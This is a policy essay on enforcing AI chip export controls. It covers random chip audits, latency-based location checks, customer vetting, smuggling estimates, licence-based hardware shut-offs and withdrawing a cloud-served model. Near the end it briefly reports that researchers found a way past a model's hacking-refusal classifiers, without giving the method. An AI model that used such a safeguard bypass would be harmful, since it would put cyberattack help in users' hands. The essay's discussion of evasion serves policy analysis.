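Operators already remove faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. They conclude that occasional requests to remove chips would add little work. Their conclusion is probably too optimistic for the newest equipment, in which 72 chips work together in one rack. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's number on it, so BIS might begin with a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It would first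 have to build a registry of who holds each chip.

A small number of random requests can reveal that a large share of chips is missing. If 10 per cent of the chips on the registry have gone to China, each request has a 90 per cent chance of picking a chip that is still in place. The chance that 29 requests in a row all do so is 0.9 to the power of 29, or about 4.7 per cent, so BIS would have about a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one missing chip. The number of requests needed depends on the share of chips missing and, for a large fleet, hardly at all on its size.

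| Share of chips diverted | Random requests needed for a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the registry is complete, that BIS chooses at random, and that nobody can bring a diverted chip back before the deadline or pass off a replica as the real one. A smuggler who learns the numbers in advance, or who keeps chips in a nearby warehouse across the border, could defeat the check.

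The 95 per cent figure also applies to the whole group from which BIS picks. If BIS spreads 29 requests across all the operators in Malaysia, it will probably learn that some chips have been diverted, but it may never send a request to a single operator that has diverted a tenth of its chips. To test each operator equally well, BIS would need to send each one 29 requests.

A missed deadline doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled. If honest owners miss the deadline 2 per cent of the time because of a strike or a customs mistake, there is about a 44 per cent chance that at least one of 29 requests to honest owners will miss it. BIS would need to follow up with a visit before punishing anyone.

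### Timing a reply

Timing a chip's replies to landmark servers, which are ordinary computers at known locations, can help to prove where the chip is. A landmark sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the signed reply takes. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. GPS would be more precise, but it is cheap to fake, and AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls.

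Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply 8 milliseconds after sending the number. The signal can have covered at most 1,600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. A chip in Guangzhou, in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Even the island of Hainan, in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply within 15 milliseconds would also rule out mainland China.

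The result needs several things to be true:

- The reply must come from the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the protection of the chip's key the main security issue, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. They re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small tests.
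- The landmark must be where the checker thinks it is, and it must report the time honestly. An attacker who takes over the landmark can invent the measurements.
- The signal must not travel faster than it does in fibre. Radio and laser links can approach 300 kilometres a millisecond. At that speed an 8-millisecond reply allows a distance of 1,200 kilometres, which still excludes Guangzhou.
- The chip must be switched on and connected. The method could not have found any of the H200s in storage in Hong Kong.

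A quick reply shows that a chip is near, but a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, tests this with measured internet delays. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach one in Osaka, so the Tokyo machine could be at most 933 kilometres away, which rules out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which allows for 4,848 kilometres, more than three times the real distance. That result would only give an official reason to investigate further. Because internet traffic often takes detours, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about as long as one to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away.

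An operator can therefore delay a reply and blame the network, but it can't make a distant chip's reply arrive early. A private fibre line avoids the detours and could fool a system that estimates distance from normal internet delays, but it can't carry a signal faster than the 200-kilometre limit allows. The checker can use that limit and treat every slow chip as unverified, though this will put some honest operators under suspicion. Placing more landmarks near the data centres reduces this problem.

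Location verification is less useful near a border. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are less than 20 miles apart. If a licence allowed chips in one and not the other, BIS would need another method.

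Checking chips' locations with landmarks costs little. IAPS thinks that several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Running fifty would cost no more than $325,000 a year. Avellar and Grunewald allow much more, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks and up to $1 million for changing the chips' built-in software, but even that is minor for a company that sells racks for millions of dollars. They suggest timing the chips' replies continuously, asking for video when a result looks odd, and saving site visits for the worst cases.

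### Checking the customer

Landmarks can't be used to identify who is renting a chip. Exporters usually identify the buyer through a know-your-customer check before the sale. Their compliance staff collect details of the buyer's registration, owners, directors and intended use, and compare the names with US government lists of restricted companies. For risky sales, such as an order much too large for the buyer's business, Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to also use services that search company records for hidden owners.

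The exporter pays for the staff and the searches. The check can miss a new front company, which may have a clean record. Because it takes place before delivery, it also can't detect a new owner a year later or a customer who starts renting the chips the following month. In November 2026, BIS began requiring exporters to ask how data centres vet their own customers, which partly fills this gap.

An audit tests whether the exporter really made these checks. An accredited auditor would review the files, and BIS could automatically compare the reports with shipping records to find large customers for whom nobody had filed a check. Exporters would have to report which customers had crossed the size limit, but an exporter that wanted to avoid questions could leave some out. If exporters chose and paid their auditors, they would have a reason to pick lenient ones. BIS could reduce that problem by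 assigning the auditors itself.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to find out who received or used a shipment. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, after noticing signs that chips might have been diverted. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* gives the rest of the timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore law enforcement and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

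The two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang when they published this account on 16 November 2026. Singapore had been running its own inquiry since February 2025 into possible false declarations connected with server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Megaspeed told Greenwood and Cameron that Huang left the company in August 2025. Singapore's police had found no offence but were still investigating, and Singapore had barred Huang from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

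US officials suspect that someone physically moved chips to a forbidden destination, which an inspector could test by counting them. They also suspect that Chinese companies used the chips remotely in data centres abroad, which a count might miss because every chip could be where it belongs. Much of the industry thought that such rentals were legal before November 2026. Nobody has publicly proved either suspicion. Senator Maria Cantwell complained to the commerce secretary that his department had put off restricting Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

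Nvidia vets its own cloud partners. A supplier is badly placed to vet a customer whose head is close to the supplier's own chief executive, which is a reason to have someone outside the supplier repeat the most important checks.

### Checking what the computing is for

Finding out what a customer does with the chips is the hardest of the three tasks. The simplest check is to compare the customer's stated purpose with its known business. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips, for example, should have to explain why. Auditors with local knowledge could make this comparison from company accounts and public registers, with little burden on the customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method low because a competent smuggler would set up or buy a company whose business explains the chips.

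In an audit of computing capacity, the operator uses the data centre's own records to work out how many chips each customer had, for how long, and what fraction of their peak speed they achieved. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, that fraction and the seconds they ran gives the total number of operations. For instance, a customer that runs 757 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed performs nearly 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 per cent of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights.

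The total would help detect a large training run. To check compliance with the limit in the November rule, an auditor needs only the number and type of chips assigned to each restricted company. In either case, the operator does most of the work and has to show an outsider commercial records that its customers may want to keep private.

Such an audit can miss a customer that divides its work among several operators, unless the operators share information as banks do about fraud. It also relies on the operator's records, which would not show whether a customer had switched from product recommendations, which are exempt, to training a chatbot. To find out, the auditor would need to look at the customer's software or trust the customer's description. Even complete records would not settle every case, because some dangerous work, perhaps including weapons design, may need only a modest number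 of chips.

### How many chips have been smuggled

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The most careful public estimate is still from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. They put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The top of the range is at least twenty times the bottom, so the estimate is even less precise than those of how many American arms went missing on the way to the Afghan resistance.

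Other evidence suggests that the bottom of the range is too low, at least for later years. Press reports have described at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over chips worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Super Micro case alone, at $2.5 billion, would account for a large share. That amount would buy about 67,000 chips at $37,500 each, the rough earlier price of an H200 with its part of the server, or 36,000 at the price reported for Aolani's newer chips. Some of these servers may never have reached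 China, and the charges are unproven.

These figures can't be added together, because the same chips may appear in a press report, an indictment and an estimate. Court cases also provide little evidence about smugglers who haven't been caught. Still, if the middle estimate is about right, more chips were smuggled into China in 2024 than the tens of thousands of licensed H200s that had probably arrived there by late 2026.

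Paying people who know about the smuggling is a cheap way to improve the evidence. A warehouse worker who packed dummy servers, for example, would know more about them than an inspector who examined them for an afternoon. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. The bill then still needed the House's approval.

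### Counting American weapons in Ukraine

The United States has tried to count exported goods by serial number in much worse conditions. Its programme for monitoring exported weapons has stricter rules for sensitive items, such as Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision equipment. American officials should normally record each one within 90 days of arrival and check it every year after that. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a few officials in Kyiv had to do this for tens of thousands of items, many of them at the front, where the officials could not go.

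In January 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that, as of June 2023, inventories were overdue for just over $1 billion of the about $1.7 billion worth of such equipment for Ukraine, or 59 per cent. An overdue inventory only means that nobody had confirmed in time where the item was, though newspapers sometimes presented the figure as $1 billion of missing weapons. The inspector general did not try to determine whether anyone had diverted weapons.

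In December 2022, the Defense Department had begun letting Ukrainian troops report on equipment near the front themselves and supplied scanners for reading the labels. The backlog shrank in the first half of 2023, but the United States now depended on the recipient for much of its information. In March 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that officials sometimes recorded weapons as delivered weeks before they reached Ukraine. Errors in these initial records make every later count less reliable.

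Chips are easier to count than weapons because they stay in one building for years and are not used up in combat, but the record in Ukraine suggests two precautions. BIS should not announce a duty to check every chip unless it has the staff or technology to do it, because a large backlog hides the few cases that matter. It should also start the register when chips leave the factory, since officials in Kyiv had trouble rebuilding records for weapons that had already gone to the front.

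### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced an optional monitoring program called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. Operators can use it to see the condition of their chips and verify the chips' identity by attestation. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the program compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies, such as Aolani, that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia will use the program to confirm where the neoclouds' chips are when BIS carries out an inspection, and it will continue to visit customers' sites.

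The program already covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of those Nvidia has sold. Nvidia had not said when the new requirement would start or what would happen to a customer that refused, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The likely penalty is the loss of further chips. A smuggler would not install the program, so Nvidia will learn most from the chips it has sold that never report. To identify them, it has to know how many chips each neocloud bought, including through server makers and resellers.

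Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would also have to report credible signs of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

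On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence package, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congressional leaders had yet to release the text, both houses still had to vote, and the president had to sign it. The Act will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Eastland writes that companies could use location tracking or "inventory monitoring". Depending on the wording, a company might therefore be able to comply by keeping good records, without timing chips' replies to locate them.

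Supporters argue that location checks are cheap, use features already in modern chips and would let BIS send its few inspectors where they are needed. IAPS adds that better evidence about individual chips could reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries. This should appeal to operators in Malaysia, who now need a licence partly because of what other companies there may have done.

An industry group that includes Nvidia replied that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the timing method already has commercial uses and has worked in a demonstration on H100s. Nvidia's announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. But a demonstration with a cooperative operator does not test the method against someone trying to fool it, and the industry is right that nobody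 has published a large trial under those adversarial conditions.

The companies' other objection concerns security and trust. Nvidia summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Any channel through which a chip reports to an outsider gives attackers something new to study, and Chinese buyers of the H200 were already worried about hidden vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates the clause it quotes when it responds that the bill prohibits such features. The clause says only that the bill may not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add them voluntarily, and another law could require them.

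Resellers are more concerned about delay. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced new compliance requirements. He said he would install Nvidia's program at once if that helped his customers get their chips approved. BIS could offer such help with approval in its licensing policy, which would give operators a commercial reason to prove where their chips are.

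## Building a shut-off into exported chips

A location check can show BIS that a chip has gone to China, but the chip will keep working there. To be able to shut it off, the supplier would have to build in a control before the sale. Because a smuggler can block an "off" signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet, most designs use a chip that needs regular permission to keep running and stops if it gets none. This is called a deadman's switch. As far as the public record shows, no AI chip on sale works this way.

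### A licence that runs out

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that changes only the firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip:

1. A regulator writes a small file for one chip. It contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
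2. The operator loads the file. The firmware checks the signature, confirms that the file is for this chip and rejects licences it has used before.
3. The firmware permanently records the licence number and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
4. The chip uses up the allowance as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

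For this to work, the chip must refuse any firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, and any older, signed firmware without the lock. In 2021 Nvidia put a similar restriction on some of its graphics cards, limiting how fast they could mine cryptocurrency, but then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model. The regulator also has to protect its key, because anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences.

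The chip must record each used licence in memory that its owner cannot rewrite, so that nobody can use a licence twice. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 has such memory, but it may hold only tens or hundreds of records. With space for 100, a chip could accept daily licences for just over three months, or 90-day licences for nearly 25 years. In practice the space would run out sooner, because switching the chip off ends its current licence early.

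The chip checks the licence itself, so a network failure does no harm until the allowance runs out. An operator could apply by email and carry the licences into an isolated data centre on a memory stick. But smugglers could do much the same through a front company in Malaysia, which could apply for licences and email them to whoever has the chips in China. The regulator would keep granting them until an inspection or a location check showed that the chips had moved.

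Petrie thought that firmware licences could reach new and existing chips within a year. Two years later, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classed hardware off-switches as plausible ideas without a working prototype.

### Thousands of locks in one chip

A single flaw in firmware may let an attacker bypass the whole lock. To avoid this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small locks into the chip's circuits. Each lock controls something the chip cannot work without, such as addition or the routing of data. Each lock also generates a random number, and the authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 locks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip the size of the H100.

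The chip stores no secret that an attacker could extract, but the authoriser's key still needs protection, and someone has to check that the factory built the locks as designed. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that an operator whose network fails has time to use a satellite link or a courier. A power cut is more serious, because every lock starts with no allowance when the chip is switched on, however much it had before.

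This design also has yet to be built. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would stay in use outside any such system during the transition. The H200s stored in Hong Kong, for example, could at most get new firmware.

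### Slowing chips down and keeping them apart

A chip can be slowed instead of shut down when its allowance runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting a chip's operations in firmware or hardware, then either shutting the chip down or severely slowing it at the limit. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence would run at 1 per cent of its normal speed, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would do the work of 100.

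The nearest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already built into a processor. It shows that a company can sell hardware with a licence lock, but its customers are not trying to evade an export ban. Nvidia's H100 can already count its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and the operator can reach them through the firmware. A usage limit would need counters that the operator cannot alter. As with the licence, the chip would keep working through a network failure until its allowance ran out.

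Ma and Forzani (2026) look for ways to slow a chip by degrees in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They simulated Nvidia's A100 and restricted its cache, a small store of data close to the processing circuits. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size made the chip up to 80 per cent slower at processing a user's request but barely affected how fast it generated the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond had roughly the opposite effect. They want to restrain dangerous AI models, but a supplier could use the same circuits against a customer without a licence. An 80 per cent slowdown may be too mild for that, because 10,000 H100s would still do the work of 2,000, more than twice what the November rule lets restricted companies use in one data centre without a licence.

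Another proposal would let chips run at full speed but only in small groups. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange corrections to it, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else.

BIS once asked for comments on limiting data sent outside an approved group of chips to 1 gigabyte a second. The effect would depend on whether the limit applied to each chip or to many chips together. A model with 70 billion parameters can produce 140 gigabytes of corrections in one training step. Sending these would take over two minutes if 128 chips shared one link at that speed, but about one second if each chip had its own. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop large training runs while permitting legitimate scientific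 computing.

A linking limit needs no renewal, so a network failure doesn't affect it, but the supplier also has nothing to withdraw later. The chip would have to protect its list of permitted partners from the owner and apply the limit to every route by which data can leave. Ansari rates such limits as speculative inside the chip but achievable soon in the equipment around it. Meanwhile, developers are learning to train models over slower links, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

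### Who holds the keys

*Resourced Authority* (2026) distinguishes enforcement, which the chip does quickly by itself, from the slower decision to sign the next licence, which is made by whoever holds the signing key. Several parties could share that power by each holding a key.

Suppose the United States, Malaysia and an independent body each hold a key for signing the licences that the chips need to run. If a licence needs all three signatures, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If it needs only one, the United States can't stop the chips while either of the others is willing to sign. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) mentions a similar arrangement, in which a licence from any of a set of governments is enough. If a licence needs two signatures, the United States must persuade one other party to refuse. The two-signature rule protects the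 operator from a quarrel with Washington, but it also takes away much of the control the United States wanted.

The number of signatures required also affects reliability. If each of three offices is out of action 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a system that needs all three will be unable to issue licences for nearly 11 days a year. If any two are enough, it will be down for less than three hours a year. Each party has to keep its own key safe, and a thief would need as many keys as the licence needs signatures. Software that combines several signatures is common elsewhere, but Ansari knows of no prototype for controlling AI training. Nobody has settled who would choose the key-holders, or what happens if one doesn't respond.

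### Ten thousand chips with 90-day licences

Suppose an operator in Malaysia runs 10,000 H100s day and night. Each renewal restores a chip's allowance to 90 days, and the operator renews when 30 days are left.

If the United States decides to cut the operator off, the chips will run for another 30 to 90 days, depending on how recently the licence was renewed. Ninety days gives the operator 21.6 million hours of chip time, enough to train DeepSeek's V3 more than seven times. A 90-day licence is therefore a poor way to stop a training run just found to be dangerous. It works better against smuggling, because a chip that might have worked for five years stops within three months of the first refusal.

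The chip cannot detect whether a renewal was refused or the connection failed, so the 30 days in reserve that protect an honest operator during an outage also let a refused operator keep running. The table shows the same cluster with other licence periods, each renewed when a third of the period remains. It assumes that each chip earns $2 an hour, or $480,000 a day for the whole cluster, and that a clerk wrongly refuses a renewal and takes two weeks to correct the mistake.

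| Licence period | Longest run after a decision to stop | Outage the cluster can always survive | Licences needed a year | Income lost through the clerk's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 days | 1 day | 1.8 million | $6.2 million |
| 30 days | 30 days | 10 days | 183,000 | $1.9 million |
| 90 days | 90 days | 30 days | 61,000 | None |
| 360 days | 360 days | 120 days | 15,000 | None |

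Chips lose their allowances in a power cut, so an honest operator would need 10,000 new licences at once, even if the old ones had 80 days to run. Under Petrie's firmware design, the operator could keep spare licences, but each spare would give an operator who had been refused new ones another 90 days. Petrie suggests that the regulator should demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before it issues more.

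The operator could also renew the licences for about 167 chips a day, so that they don't all expire on the same date. A faulty batch of licences would then stop only a small part of the cluster, and engineers could find the fault before it affected more chips. After a deliberate refusal to renew, the cluster would shrink gradually between day 30 and day 90.

### Would a shut-off make riskier exports possible?

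Petrie argues that chip companies might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers who are otherwise off limits. A supplier that sells chips outright to a doubtful customer risks losing control of them for their whole working life. Licences that last 90 days limit that loss to the time it takes to notice a breach plus up to 90 days. If BIS needs a year to notice, the customer can use the chips for up to about fifteen months after the breach. That is a real improvement, but its size depends mostly on how quickly BIS notices.

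A shut-off, like the disconnection of rented chips, is a much greater threat to a company that serves customers every day than to one that has already copied out a finished model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports supplementing export controls with chips that deactivate in unauthorised places, and describes this as a way to reduce smuggling but not end it. If officials trusted the switch too much and approved riskier sales as a result, more chips could end up in the wrong hands than before.

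The buyer also has to accept the shut-off. The United States would most want one in chips sold to China, but the Chinese government has already objected to much milder measures.

### The dispute between legislators, Nvidia and China

In 2025 a US lawmaker proposed location checks and "boot restrictions", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. Boot restrictions would stop a chip from starting under certain conditions. The Chip Security Act, introduced that May, was more cautious. The draft required location checks first and a government study of stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, before anyone could make those compulsory, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A December 2026 summary of the bill in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* still mentioned no shut-off, so Congress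 seems unlikely to require one soon.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker version of the H100 made for Chinese customers. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator cited American AI experts for its claim that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely.

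Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a shut-off in an H20. The accusation may have come from the American proposals, which were about what chips could be made to do. China still has some reason for concern. If the H20 has the same protection as the H100, it accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Nvidia could put a lock in an update. A Chinese customer could decline the update, but it would have trouble checking every update it accepted.

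Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia responded in August with a post in English and Chinese. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, states that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and calls a kill switch a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. This criticism is partly right about licensing. Someone who stole the signing key could run chips without permission but couldn't use the key to stop other people's chips. However, anyone who destroyed every copy of the key, or blocked renewals for long enough, could stop every chip that depended on it. Backups and longer licences reduce this danger but make control slower. Nvidia's own firmware key is already a central weakness, but that is not a good reason to add another.

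The post also lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the equipment that uses Nvidia chips. That objection is weaker against a rule that covers only data-centre chips, and CSIS notes that the Chip Security Act excluded consumer hardware and devices outside data centres.

Nvidia compares a shut-off to the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that let the government recover the keys to private communications. Researchers found flaws in it, and foreign competitors advertised products without government access. The comparison is imperfect because a shut-off doesn't have to read anyone's data. But Petrie's locks would send about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers out of the chip, and he acknowledges that the operators of a secure data centre might worry about what else those numbers contained.

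Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, recalled that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the tracking measures were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. Tracking is much easier to accept than a shut-off because a tracking error does not stop a customer's machines.

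#### If the customer knows about the switch

Nvidia devotes much of its post to attacking controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. A supplier could meet that objection by publishing the shut-off's design and letting customers hire a laboratory to inspect it. Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Customers could also test in advance what happens when a licence expires, and might insist that some basic functions always keep working.

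This would answer the charge of a secret backdoor, provided the inspections also covered later firmware. But Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, which a driver would dislike even if the manual disclosed it. An inspection can show how the switch works, but not whether the US government will use it in a future trade dispute. The customer would need other protection against that, such as a share of the keys or a long notice period. Ansari regards this political objection as the main one, since many states would not accept a foreign power being able to disable their computers.

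### The F-35 and the limits of the comparison

Some American allies have the same worry about the F-35 fighter. In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, European politicians asked whether it could disable the F-35s it had sold to their countries. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied that the aircraft had no kill switch, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have since reconsidered or pulled back from purchases over cost, independence and American control through embedded software.

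The United States doesn't need a remote switch to ground a foreign F-35 fleet eventually, because the aircraft depends on continued supply:

- Spare parts come largely from a shared international pool managed by the United States. Without them, a fleet shrinks as aircraft break down.
- Maintenance software tracks each aircraft's parts and repairs. Crews could probably work around its loss for a while, but with more effort and more risk.
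- Mission data files help the aircraft to recognise enemy radars and missiles. Most foreign operators rely on laboratories in the United States for them. An F-35 can fly with old files, but it becomes more vulnerable as its enemies change their equipment.

How long a fleet would last depends on its stocks and on help from other countries. Iran lost American support for its F-14 fighters after its 1979 revolution and kept some of them flying for decades with smuggled and homemade parts.

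AI chips need much less from their supplier than fighter jets do. An American supercomputing centre recorded a failure rate of about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose around 45 a year and still have nearly 9,800 working after five years without replacements. The chips would also keep running their existing software, though they might miss security fixes and support for new models. Withholding support can therefore ground a fighter fleet long before it stops a data centre, which is why some people want a shut-off in chips. For the same reason, Nvidia can give foreign buyers more independence than F-35 buyers have, as long as it leaves the shut-off out.

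## Withdrawing a cloud service or a model

A company that runs an AI model on its own machines can cut off access without a built-in lock by no longer answering requests. Cutting off one customer while still serving the rest is harder, because the company needs information about its users. When those users reach the model through a reseller or another company's cloud, the intermediary often has most of that information.

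### Five places to make the cut

Suppose an American developer sells access to its model through a cloud company in Singapore. A local software firm uses the model to build an assistant for accountants, which it sells to 3,000 offices across Asia. One of those offices turns out to belong to a Chinese arms maker. The developer, or the US government acting through it, could cut at any of these points:

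- An account. The developer only needs to know which account to close. But the accountants have no account with the developer, and all 3,000 offices' requests may arrive under the software firm's name. To block one office, the developer needs the firm to label each customer's requests or to do the blocking itself.
- A region. The developer needs to know where requests come from, which it can estimate from network addresses, phone numbers and billing details. Users can hide their location by sending traffic through a server elsewhere, and innocent users in the region lose service along with the target.
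- An ownership group. The developer needs company records, since a network address in Singapore doesn't reveal a parent company in Beijing.
- A reseller's contract. The developer can end its dealings with the software firm without knowing anything about the users. All 3,000 offices then lose the assistant, and the firm may sue if the contract did not allow this.
- The whole service. The developer doesn't need to know anything about anyone, and every user loses the model.

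A supplier that knows little about its users has to cut off access broadly. Closing accounts also works badly against a customer who expects it. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, partly through services that resell access. Each account averaged under 700 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might have, so few would have stood out by volume alone.

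### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 to its customers from the first day (AWS, 2026).

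Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Trump administration. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two accounts of what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the bypass gave users the working parts of a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

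Anthropic later tested this, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If these tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from foreign hackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

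The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent his letter on Friday 12 June, and it reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter did not order a shutdown or give a reason for the restriction.

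Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. The government doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments on it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors to particular Chinese buyers. The department had apparently never before sent one that covered every foreigner.

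An unnamed source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. By midnight, Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 and a second model for everyone.

#### Why Americans lost access too

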